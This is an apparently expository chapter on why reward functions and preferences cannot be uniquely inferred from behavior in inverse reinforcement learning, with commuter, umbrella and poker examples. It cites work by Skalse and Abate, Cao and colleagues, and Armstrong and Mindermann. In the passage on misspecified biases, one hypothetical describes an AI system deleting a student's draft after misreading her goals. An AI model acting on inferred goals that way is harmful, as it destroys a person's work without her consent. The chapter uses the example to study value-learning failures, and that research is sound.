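Shaping gives many reward functions that fit the same policy. A short proof shows that no others fit if the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

1. Divide the formula for the probability of action a by the formula for action b. The sums cancel, and taking logarithms gives log[P(a | s)/P(b | s)] = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)). If the observer knows β, the policy reveals the gaps between action values in each state, but not their level.
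2. Suppose reward functions r and r' produce the same policy. The gaps are then the same, so the action values in each state can differ only by a constant. Call it Φ(s), so that Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).
3. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, so r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max_b Q(s', b)]. The same equation holds for r' and Q'. Substituting step 2 into it gives r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), which is potential shaping.

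*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved a result of this kind in 2002 for economic models of choice over time. Cao and colleagues proved one for maximum-entropy agents, and Skalse and Abate proved one for Boltzmann-rational agents as defined here. A maximum-entropy agent resembles a Boltzmann-rational one but receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. It maximizes the discounted sum of r + αH, where the entropy H measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the available actions, and α sets the size of the bonus. Its choice probabilities have the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but its action values include the bonuses it will receive later.

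Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. Clara has four rewards and her policy gives two numbers, which leaves the potentials of Home and Office free. Lowering both potentials by 2 adds 1 to all four rewards, which makes no meaningful difference. But changing only one potential can turn Clara's rewards into David's.

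If the observer doesn't know β, they also can't determine the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change the policy, because the formula depends only on the product of reward and β. A person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares less but chooses more carefully.

### A reward for doing what one does

In Cao and colleagues' version of the theorem, the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state. For each such choice, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed maximum-entropy policy π:

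r(s, a) = α·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

If every v(s) is zero and α is 1, then r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which Rawat and Rust call a trivial estimator. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. Clara takes the better action with probability 0.73 and the worse one with probability 0.27, so her rewards would be about −0.31 and −1.31. These rewards reproduce her behavior exactly because every state is worth zero, so the future doesn't affect her choice, and the exponential of log π(a | s) is π(a | s).

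The same method works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, including the policy of someone who decides everything by tossing a coin. It attributes Clara's trips to the office to her tendency to go there, which doesn't explain why she goes. A perfect fit to behavior is therefore weak evidence that a reward function describes what someone wants.

Something close to the trivial solution also occurs in practice. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted, because they make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. If the agent thinks ahead, the inferred rewards will mix what it enjoys now with what it hopes to gain later. Such a method would assign David a higher reward for staying at the office than for leaving. That ranking is correct but incomplete, because it wouldn't show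 that he is miserable there.

### Optimal and noisy policies compared

Skalse and Abate compare the three most common behavioral models and describe exactly which changes to the reward each of them leaves undetected.

| Behavioral model | What the policy reveals | Changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions best |
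| Boltzmann-rational, with β known | How far apart the action values are in each state | Potential shaping, and shifts between possible next states that keep the average reward the same |
| Maximum-entropy, with α known | The same, with action values that include the bonus for randomness | The same as for a Boltzmann-rational policy |

An optimal policy narrows down the possible reward functions the least. To construct a reward function that fits one, we can choose any value for each state. We then give each best action the reward that makes its value equal to the state's value, and every other action any reward that makes its value lower. If Clara never errs and we set both states' values to zero, going to the office and staying there must each have a reward of 0. Staying at home and leaving the office can have any negative rewards, whether −0.01 or −1,000,000.

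The size of those numbers matters when the best plan isn't available. Suppose one commuter loses 1 for each day she stays at home and 100 each time she leaves the office, while another loses 100 for each day she stays at home and 1 each time she leaves the office. Both do best by going to the office and remaining there. But suppose they are at home and must either never move or switch places every day. The first commuter does better by never moving, because she loses 2 in total instead of about 67. The second does better by switching, because she loses less than 1 instead of 200. Skalse and Abate prove that an optimal policy leaves some ambiguity of this kind in every environment except one with a single state and two actions.

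If an agent follows a Boltzmann-rational policy, an observer can distinguish reward functions that favor the same action by different amounts, because the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. A commuter who would lose 100 units of reward by leaving the office almost never leaves, while one who would lose 1 leaves fairly often. An observer can therefore learn more from an agent who errs than from one who never does. This assumes that the errors follow the Boltzmann formula, which is a large assumption about people.

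The table's entry for optimal policies also depends on Skalse and Abate's assumption that the agent takes each action that is tied for best at least some of the time. Under this assumption, the zero reward doesn't fit Clara, because she always goes to the office and an indifferent person would sometimes stay at home. Without the assumption, the zero reward fits again, because she might be indifferent and go out of habit.

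Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which exposes an ambiguity that earlier work could not represent. Ng and Russell's rewards depend only on the state, and those of Cao and colleagues on the state and the action. Suppose Clara's train is late on half of her trips. She might value a punctual trip at 4 and a late one at 0, or she might not mind delays and value every trip at 2. The average is 2 either way, and all three models of behavior depend only on the average, so we can't tell from her choices whether she cares about punctuality. Rewards for outcomes that never happen can take any value without changing behavior. In the two-place example, letting rewards depend on the next state gives eight rewards instead of four, but a Boltzmann-rational policy still supplies only two numbers.

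Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy rank all policies in the same order in that environment. A study by Barnes and colleagues, described by Rawat and Rust, suggests that inferred rewards can be useful without being unique. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The system could recommend a flatter road whether drivers avoided the hill to save fuel or out of fear.

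### Two fields reach the same result

Economists and machine learning researchers reached these results largely independently. Rawat and Rust trace the economic work, known as dynamic discrete choice, to the 1980s. Economists wanted to predict how people would respond to new policies such as taxes, and by the early 1990s they had shown that behavior over time does not determine rewards without further assumptions. IRL began more than a decade after the economic work, among researchers who wanted machines to learn tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward function. Cao and colleagues trace the question back further, to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could infer from a controller's actions what cost function it was minimizing.

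Economic models and maximum-entropy IRL explain random-looking behavior differently. In the economic models, people always choose what is best for them but have reasons the observer cannot see. If Clara stays at home on 27% of mornings, she may have a headache on those mornings. In maximum-entropy IRL, she stays at home on some mornings because she benefits from varying what she does. Kang proves that, with the standard assumptions about how the hidden reasons vary and a matching bonus for randomness, the two accounts use the same reward function and predict exactly the same choices. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the randomness of their own behavior, and headaches do seem the more natural explanation. But that is a judgment about people that a record of Clara's choices could not confirm.

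Economists usually remove the remaining ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in each state, which Rawat and Rust call an anchor action. For the commuters, an observer might assume that staying at home and leaving the office are both worth 0. This forces both potentials to be zero and recovers Clara's rewards correctly. But it also assigns Clara's rewards to David, for whom leaving the office is really worth −10, and the observer can't detect the error from his behavior because the model still fits it perfectly.

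Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, since it does not limit which policies the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions. These views are compatible because the choice of anchor does not affect how well the model describes what David does, but may largely determine what it implies about whether he is happy in his job.

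### How far a reward function can stand for a motive

Two reward functions can differ without representing different motives. Adding 1 to all of Clara's rewards, for example, doesn't give her a new reason to go to work. Other cases are less clear. If Φ(Office) is 2 and Φ(Home) is 0, shaping turns her rewards into 2 for going to the office, 0 for staying there, −2 for leaving and 0 for staying at home. These rewards could describe someone who enjoys arriving at the office and hates leaving but feels nothing in between. They could also describe Clara's ordinary enjoyment of her work, counted in advance on the day she sets out. Whether they represent a new motive depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure, which the mathematics of IRL doesn't specify.

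Two motives can also share one reward function. Clara gets a reward of 1 for each day she stays at the office, whether she stays for the salary, for her friends or because she promised her mother to keep the job. Her reward function records how strongly she favors staying but not why, just as Miriam's utility function left out why she wanted a flu shot. An observer who learned Clara's exact rewards could tell her apart from David but still would not know her motive in the ordinary sense.

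A more detailed description of the states can help tell the two motives apart. If the observer records whether Clara's friends are in the office each day, friendship and salary can have different reward functions. The friendship reward for staying is zero on days when her friends are away, while the salary reward is the same every day. But this helps only if her friends are sometimes away. If they come in every day, the observer never sees what Clara does without them, and both reward functions fit her behavior.

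## Why goals, beliefs and mistakes cannot be told apart by behavior alone

An observer who infers Clara's rewards has to assume that she knows where each action leads and that her errors follow a known formula. With a real person, the observer usually has to infer goals, beliefs and mistakes from the same behavior. An explanation may fit everything the person does and still be wrong about all three.

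### Two people who carry umbrellas

Hausman objects to revealed preference theory because choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. When Sam ate the wasabi, for example, his choice depended on what he believed about it as well as what he wanted. Thoma's remedy is to describe the options as the person sees them, but an observer can't do that without knowing what the person believes.

Suppose Eva and Frank are each deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

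| Person | Probability of rain | Value of the umbrella in rain | Value in dry weather | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.25 | +8 | −2 | 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5 |
| Frank | 0.5 | +4 | −3 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 |

Eva and Frank both take an umbrella. Eva thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, while Frank thinks rain is as likely as not but minds getting wet less.

Their agreement goes beyond this one choice. The expected utility of an action a is

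EU(a) = Σ p(s)·u(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability of each state of the world s, here rain or dry weather, and u(a, s) is the utility of the action in that state. Only the products p(s)·u(a, s) affect the choice. Frank's probability of rain is twice Eva's, and his utilities in rain are half of hers. His probability of dry weather is two thirds of hers, and his utilities in dry weather are one and a half times hers. If the same scaling holds for every option, the two will always choose alike. A raincoat worth +6 in rain and −1 in dry weather to Eva is worth +3 and −1.5 to Frank. Both expect to gain 0.75 from it, so both prefer it to the umbrella.

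We can't distinguish Eva from Frank by how they respond to new evidence either. Suppose dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. When Eva and Frank see dark clouds, her probability of rain rises to 0.5 and his to 0.75. Their expected gains from taking the umbrella are now 3 and 2.25, so both still take it. The evidence multiplies both people's odds of rain by the same factor, so they still rank the options the same way.

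Economists often measure beliefs with bets. Suppose a ticket costs 4 coins and pays 10 if it rains, so the buyer gains 6 coins in rain and loses 4 in dry weather. Eva thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and Frank thinks it is 50%. If a coin is always worth 1 to each of them, Eva expects to lose 1.5 and declines, while Frank expects to gain 1 and buys. But Frank might spend his money on outings that rain would spoil, so that a coin is worth 0.5 to him in rain and 1.5 in dry weather. He then expects to lose 1.5 and declines too. Economists call utility state-dependent when the same thing is worth more in some states than in others. An observer can infer someone's beliefs from a bet only if the observer already knows how the value of money to that person depends on the state.

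The ambiguity matters when someone with better information wants to help. Suppose an assistant knows that the true probability of rain is 0.3. At that probability the umbrella is worth 1 to Eva and −0.9 to Frank, so the assistant should pack one for her and not for him, even though the two have always made the same choices. The assistant could also tell them the forecast. If both adopt the 0.3 probability, Frank will leave his umbrella at home and their behavior will no longer match.

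*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker game in which the same action could serve opposite goals. Alice holds three kings and two tens, a hand that Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has them. An observer could learn more from a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards.

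### Goals and planners

Even if we know what someone believes, we don't know how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the cause of behavior into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Very different combinations of reward function and planner can produce Clara's habit of going to the office and staying there.

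| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best course of action | 1 for going to the office or staying there, 0 otherwise |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst course of action | −1 for going to the office or staying there, 0 otherwise |
| Indifferent: goes to the office whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

An assistant who helps Clara get to work benefits her if she is rational, harms her if she is anti-rational, and makes no difference to her if she is indifferent. Watching her in another town wouldn't reveal which she is. Observing an agent in enough environments can remove much of the ambiguity that comes from potential shaping, but a rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational one with reward −R behave alike in every environment.

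Any reward function fits any behavior, because a planner can ignore the rewards and still produce the observed policy. Suppose an assistant must choose between two options for Clara, each worth anywhere from −1 to 1 to her. The worst possible error leaves her 2 worse off. If the assistant knows nothing about her rewards, its safest policy is to toss a coin, which could still leave her 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that extends this to longer sequences of actions. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Clara's behavior makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

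Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose for Clara's goals, because what she wants is a fact about her. It fits the planner better, because calling one of her actions a mistake means judging it by a standard that her behavior doesn't provide.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations would not rule out an anti-rational Clara, even though she seems absurd. They argue that this would hold even if simplicity were a sign of truth, which Manski doubted. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has four premises.

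1. No pair of planner and reward function that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the policy itself. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and that step adds very little to a program.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce a degenerate pair. One such pair is an indifferent planner with rewards of zero. Another is a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for anything the person does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit.
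3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short addition. A sensible pair and its opposite are therefore about equally simple.
4. A sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about what counts as a mistake, contains a good deal of information that the policy does not.

A preference for simplicity therefore favors degenerate pairs over sensible ones. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy has 1,000,000 bits, a degenerate pair needs 100 more, and a sensible pair needs 1,000 more. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so the degenerate pair starts out 2^900 times as probable. Both pairs predict the same behavior, so no observation of behavior can change those odds.

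The first three premises hold for any ordinary programming language, although someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate, wine and everything else. They add that people in different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that one person may give different answers depending on the wording of the question. If so, the policy alone can't determine which pair is sensible.

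A critic could reply that the shortest program for a person's policy might resemble a simulation of the person's brain, and that some parts of it might represent goals. The degenerate pairs are short because they contain this program without interpreting it. This reply seems promising, but it requires the observer to look at how the behavior comes about, so the observer is no longer inferring values from behavior alone. Even if the fourth premise is false, the third still leaves R and −R tied.

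People still routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Their argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that people could not have learned these assumptions only by watching others behave. People could also draw on their own experience of wanting one thing and doing another.

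### Which behavior is the mistake?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano ran into a similar difficulty when he asked what an AI system would need to help someone. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is wide open.

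Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. A program that models a weak chess player perfectly will lose the queen just as he would. To play better on his behalf, the program needs to represent that he wanted to win and that losing the queen was a mistake. It uses an account of his mistakes to determine which parts of his behavior to discard, and Christiano writes that this account "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

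The model already predicts the lost queen, so better prediction doesn't help, as with the recommender system that predicts clicks. Christiano accepts that a simple account of mistakes can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally. He doubts it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Adding assumptions about people

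One way around these results is to give the observer labeled examples, where the person's goal is known. The observer can see how the person falls short there and expect similar mistakes elsewhere. Another way is to assume that people usually act in ways that roughly serve their goals, which rules out the anti-rational Clara.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated demonstrators moving through 14 by 14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others were shortsighted, easily tempted by small rewards nearby, or wrong about how often their moves would fail. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the demonstrators planned, then used it to infer the rewards. They computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available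 true reward it earned.

| What the method assumes | Share of the available reward, on average |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| The goals are known in 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations | 90% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal, with the details left to learning | 86% |
| Nothing about how well the demonstrator acts | 3% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument gives reason to distrust the last method, which failed almost completely to identify what the demonstrators wanted. Yet it was the best at predicting what they would do. When the demonstrator was optimal, it predicted 72% of the moves in mazes with new walls, compared with 64% for the method that began by assuming near-optimal behavior. An engineer who chose between these two methods by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worse at identifying what the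 demonstrator wanted.

Learning the planner also made the results worse. With an exact planner in place of the neural network, the researchers recovered 98% of the reward from an optimal demonstrator, but with known goals and a learned planner they recovered only 87%. All the methods assumed that a demonstrator makes the same kinds of mistakes in every maze. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since real people may be careful in one task and careless in another.

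Labels are also harder to obtain for people than for simulations. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) ask how an experimenter could collect pairs of behavior and true goals from human subjects. The experimenter would have to infer the goals from the subjects' actions or reports, which requires assumptions about their irrationality. This may not be a serious obstacle for simple tasks, because few people would dispute that a chess player in a tournament wants to win. It is more serious for goals that people disagree about or hide.

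### How much a small error matters

People's errors are not random. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that methods assuming random errors can fail when someone repeats the same error. Suppose a man would rather have fruit after lunch but takes cake on 73% of days because it is closer. An observer who treats him as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 will infer that he values cake 1 unit more than fruit, and observing a thousand more lunches will make the observer more certain of this wrong conclusion.

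Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work so badly that she writes through the night and still finishes late. An observer who instead assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing all night. An AI system acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

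An observer can also be wrong about what the options were. Suppose a shopper likes cashews best, then walnuts, then peanuts, and buys peanuts because the shop has nothing else. An observer who thinks the shop had all three will take her purchase as evidence that she likes peanuts best, and will move toward the reverse of her real ranking. Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan describe this extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). They also find that some errors about the options do much less harm than others, so an observer who has to guess may be able to guess in the safer direction.

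No observer can expect a perfect model of how preferences lead to behavior. Skalse and Abate remark that such a model would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they ask what happens when the model is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if the observer is wrong about the discount factor by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. Two reward functions at that distance are almost unrelated.

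Suppose Clara's true discount factor is 0.5, but the observer believes it is 0.51. Her true rewards fit her behavior under either value. At 0.51, so do many other rewards that differ from them by potential shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties that don't change the best behavior at that discount factor. The observer thinks all these rewards are equally good and happens to pick a set shaped with a potential of 1,000 for Home and 0 for Office. At the true discount factor, this shaping leaves an extra bonus of (0.51 − 0.5) × 1,000 = 10 for each move that ends at home, which outweighs the 1 that Clara gets from a day at the office. An assistant that maximizes these rewards with the correct discount factor will keep her at home.

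Skalse and Abate prove the same for small errors about where actions lead. Suppose an observer thinks half of Clara's trains are late, when 51% are. The observer might infer that a punctual trip is worth 1,001 to her and a late one −999, for an average of 1. At the true rate, the average is about −19. But being wrong about β is harmless on this measure, because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

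Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too find that the inferred reward can be badly wrong in the worst case, when a demonstrator differs very slightly from the model but in exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They consider this case unlikely in practice. Under two further assumptions, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average difference between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the model's. A small error in the discount factor then leads to only a small error in the reward.

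One assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, log-concavity, means roughly that once a person has started to prefer chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate further never makes them switch back. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, but their experiments suggest that it often holds. In one experiment, ten people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and tried to use it to infer the pad's position. As their model of the players improved, so did their estimate.

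Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward function fits in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers, since two reward functions can be close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. These objections are sound, but the two sets of results are compatible. In the landing game, the observer already knows that the players want to land on a pad and is missing only one number, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. If Clara's observer assumed that every reward lies between −1 and 1, a potential of 1,000 would be impossible and the leftover bonus could be no more than about 0.04. Small errors in the model are therefore much less dangerous when the observer already knows roughly what people want.

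### When mistakes are informative

Mistakes can also make goals easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of irrational agents, including shortsighted, overoptimistic and noisy ones, and gave the observer a correct model of each. In small random environments, with enough data and the right degree of irrationality, every kind but one could reveal more about its goals than a rational agent did. The exception was an agent that perceives gains and losses in a distorted way.

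A driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars no matter how much she cares about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. An observer considering four possible reward functions began by giving the true one a probability of 25%. Watching the farsighted driver left this probability almost unchanged, while watching the shortsighted driver raised it to a geometric mean of about 50%.

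This benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational, the inferences were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behavior and kept the prior. An observer who knew the kind of irrationality but not its exact strength often did better. As with the farsighted driver, rational behavior can also fail to reveal a preference simply because the situation gives the agent no chance to show it.

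### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A new subscriber to a film service may watch comedies for a month before finding out that she likes thrillers better. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about such a person from what she watches, without seeing how much she enjoys it.

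They first assume only that she is a no-regret learner. Her regret after T evenings is the enjoyment she would have had from always watching the best genre, minus the enjoyment she actually had. She is a no-regret learner if her regret divided by T shrinks toward zero as T grows. An observer can then predict her favorite well by guessing the genre she watched last. If each evening's enjoyment is between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than her regret.

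The observer can't be sure of learning anything else about her tastes. Suppose there are two genres and she watches a thriller every night. Thrillers might be worth 1 to her and comedies 0, or both might be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case, and the observer sees the same behavior, so the observer can't tell whether she would mind if thrillers disappeared from the service. The distance between the two sets of values is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so any guess must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. Over 1,000 evenings, the errors add up to at least about 354 in one of the two cases, however the observer guesses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee an average error that shrinks to zero.

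The prospects are better if she chooses Boltzmann-rationally, based on her current estimate of how much she likes each genre, and if those estimates become accurate fast enough. She then still watches a comedy now and then, and the observer can use how often she does to infer how much less she likes comedies, as with Clara's errors. Her early choices are misleading, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error then shrinks toward zero, provided she has tried every option and the observer knows β and the sum of her rewards. They leave open whether similar guarantees hold for other ways of measuring the error.

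The proofs also assume that her tastes stay fixed while she learns about them. If she moves from comedies to thrillers over a year, she may have discovered that she always liked thrillers, or her tastes may have changed. A list of the films she watched is consistent with both explanations.

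## What new situations can reveal, and which ambiguities matter

Watching someone in new surroundings can clarify her values, while watching her for longer in the same surroundings often doesn't. A single change can reveal a lot about Clara and David, the two commuters who behave identically although he may hate his job.

### The commuters become more patient

David's rewards differ from Clara's by potential shaping, which is guaranteed to leave behavior unchanged only if the discount factor and the effects of each action stay the same. Suppose the discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for both commuters, while their rewards don't change.

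An observer can't easily make people more patient, but a discount factor can also represent the chance that an arrangement will last another day. If the commuters' employer has a 50% chance of closing each night, which would end all their rewards, the discount factor is 0.5. If a new owner cuts that chance to 10%, the discount factor rises to 0.9.

| State and action | Clara's reward | David's reward | Clara's action value at 0.9 | David's action value at 0.9 |
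|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Home, go | 1 | 6 | 10 | −3 |
| Office, stay | 1 | −4 | 10 | −13 |
| Office, go | 0 | −10 | 9 | −10 |

Clara still goes to the office and stays there. David now stays at home, and if he starts at the office, he leaves. Staying at home is worth 0 to him, while going out and coming back the next day would be worth 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3, and going out for good would be worth 6 − 0.9 × 40 = −30.

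David's behavior reverses because he gets a reward of 6 for going to the office, 5 more than Clara's 1, but loses 10 the next day. At a discount factor of 0.5, losing 10 tomorrow counts as losing 5 today, which exactly cancels the extra 5. At 0.9 it counts as losing 9, so each day that ends at the office is worth −3 to David and 1 to Clara. By the same calculation, David would keep commuting at any discount factor below 0.6.

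We could not tell Clara and David apart from a thousand days of behavior at the old discount factor, but we can from a few days at the new one. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, Clara stays at home on 27% of the mornings she wakes up there, and David on 95%. If the commuter wakes up at home and stays there three mornings in a row, the odds that it is David increase about 44-fold.

### What stays open in every situation

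Some ambiguities remain no matter how the environment changes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every environment with the same states. The environments may differ in what actions are available, where those actions lead and how much the future counts. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions are equivalent exactly when one can be obtained from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

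These two changes never affect behavior. A constant is a bonus that the agent gets whatever it does, and multiplying every reward by 100 is like counting in cents instead of dollars. Any other change can affect behavior, as a lottery shows. Suppose Clara cares only about where she is, and we assign a value of 0 to home, the worst place, and 1 to the office, the best. An observer offers her a choice between spending every day in a café and a lottery that sends her to the office for good with probability p, and home for good otherwise. If a day in the café is worth 0.7 to her, she takes the lottery only when p is above 0.7. A reward function that gave the café 0.6 would wrongly predict that she accepts at p = 0.65. The values for the worst and best places are arbitrary, but once they are set, her choices determine all the others.

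The one exception is that no series of experiments can rule out an agent whose rewards are all equal, since any behavior is consistent with equal rewards. Amin and Singh accept this and ask only that a method find the right answer when the agent does care about something.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer add known rewards. Suppose a day at home is worth 0 to Clara and a day at the office is worth between −1 and 1 coin. The observer charges a fee for each day at the office and sees whether she stays or goes home for good. If she stays when there is no fee but leaves when it is 0.5, the office is worth between 0 and 0.5, and the next fee to try is 0.25. Each choice halves the range, so ten choices narrow it from 2 coins to about 0.002. The fees also reveal the scale of Clara's rewards, because she would tolerate fees ten times as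 high if her rewards were ten times as large. Only a constant added to all her rewards remains unknown.

Amin and colleagues call the remaining ambiguity "merely representational and of no real consequence", which is true for predicting what someone will do but not always for judging how well their life is going. If rewards measure well-being, subtracting 100 from all of Clara's would turn a pleasant life into a miserable one without changing any of her choices between places. The unit of reward also matters when someone has one theater ticket to give away and two friends who want it. Both would choose the theater over staying at home, but their choices between evenings out may not show who would enjoy it more.

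### When two environments are enough

Observers can rarely design as many environments as they like, but Cao and colleagues prove that two can be enough to infer an agent's rewards, even when those rewards depend on the action as well as the state. Suppose an observer knows a maximum-entropy agent's policy in two environments, or at two discount factors, and the rewards are the same in both. Many reward functions fit each policy, but the true one must fit both. If the two settings differ in the right way, the reward functions that fit both policies are identical up to a constant.

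The commuters' discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 differ in the right way. Suppose two reward functions both fit at 0.5, so that shaping with some potential Φ turns one into the other. If both also fit at 0.9, shaping with some potential Ψ must make the same change there. For every move from a state s to a state s', this requires

0.5Φ(s') − Φ(s) = 0.9Ψ(s') − Ψ(s)

- Staying at home gives −0.5Φ(Home) = −0.1Ψ(Home), so Ψ(Home) = 5Φ(Home).
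- Staying at the office gives Ψ(Office) = 5Φ(Office) in the same way.
- Going to the office gives 0.5Φ(Office) − Φ(Home) = 4.5Φ(Office) − 5Φ(Home), so Φ(Home) = Φ(Office).

The potential is the same in both places, so the shaping only adds a constant to every reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of settings value-distinguishing when any change to the rewards, other than adding the same amount to all of them, would change the agent's behavior in at least one setting. The observer can also infer the unit of reward, because they know how much weight the agents give to keeping their choices random.

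A second setting can also expose a false assumption. In a single environment, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward function. For the commuters, two policies supply four independent numbers, while the four rewards contain only three once we ignore the constant. So if Clara's tastes changed along with her circumstances, there may be no reward function that fits both policies, and the observer will know that an assumption is wrong. This check can't catch every error, because a rational agent and an anti-rational one with the opposite rewards behave alike in every environment.

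The theorem is also less useful when the two settings are nearly the same. If the discount factor rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, a Boltzmann-rational Clara takes the better action 73.1% of the time and David 71.1%. An observer would need about 2,000 days of observations for that gap to reach twice the typical sampling error. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the inferred rewards unless the settings differ enough.

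Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run by counting independent equations, and extend it to any number of settings. In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and some of its moves went to a random neighboring square. The researchers recovered its rewards up to a constant by comparing a setting where 20% of moves were random with one where 40% were. Comparing two discount factors in the same grid also worked.

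They also prove that no number of settings is enough when the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather. Suppose Clara's rewards are all 5 lower on rainy days. She can't make the rain stop, and the loss is the same whatever she does, so it never affects her choices. An observer could learn how much more she likes the office than her home when it rains, but not whether rain makes her miserable. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of her choices until someone offers her a job in a sunnier city. Her choice then partly determines the weather she lives in, so the reward she loses on rainy days may determine whether she moves.

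### Learning from an opponent

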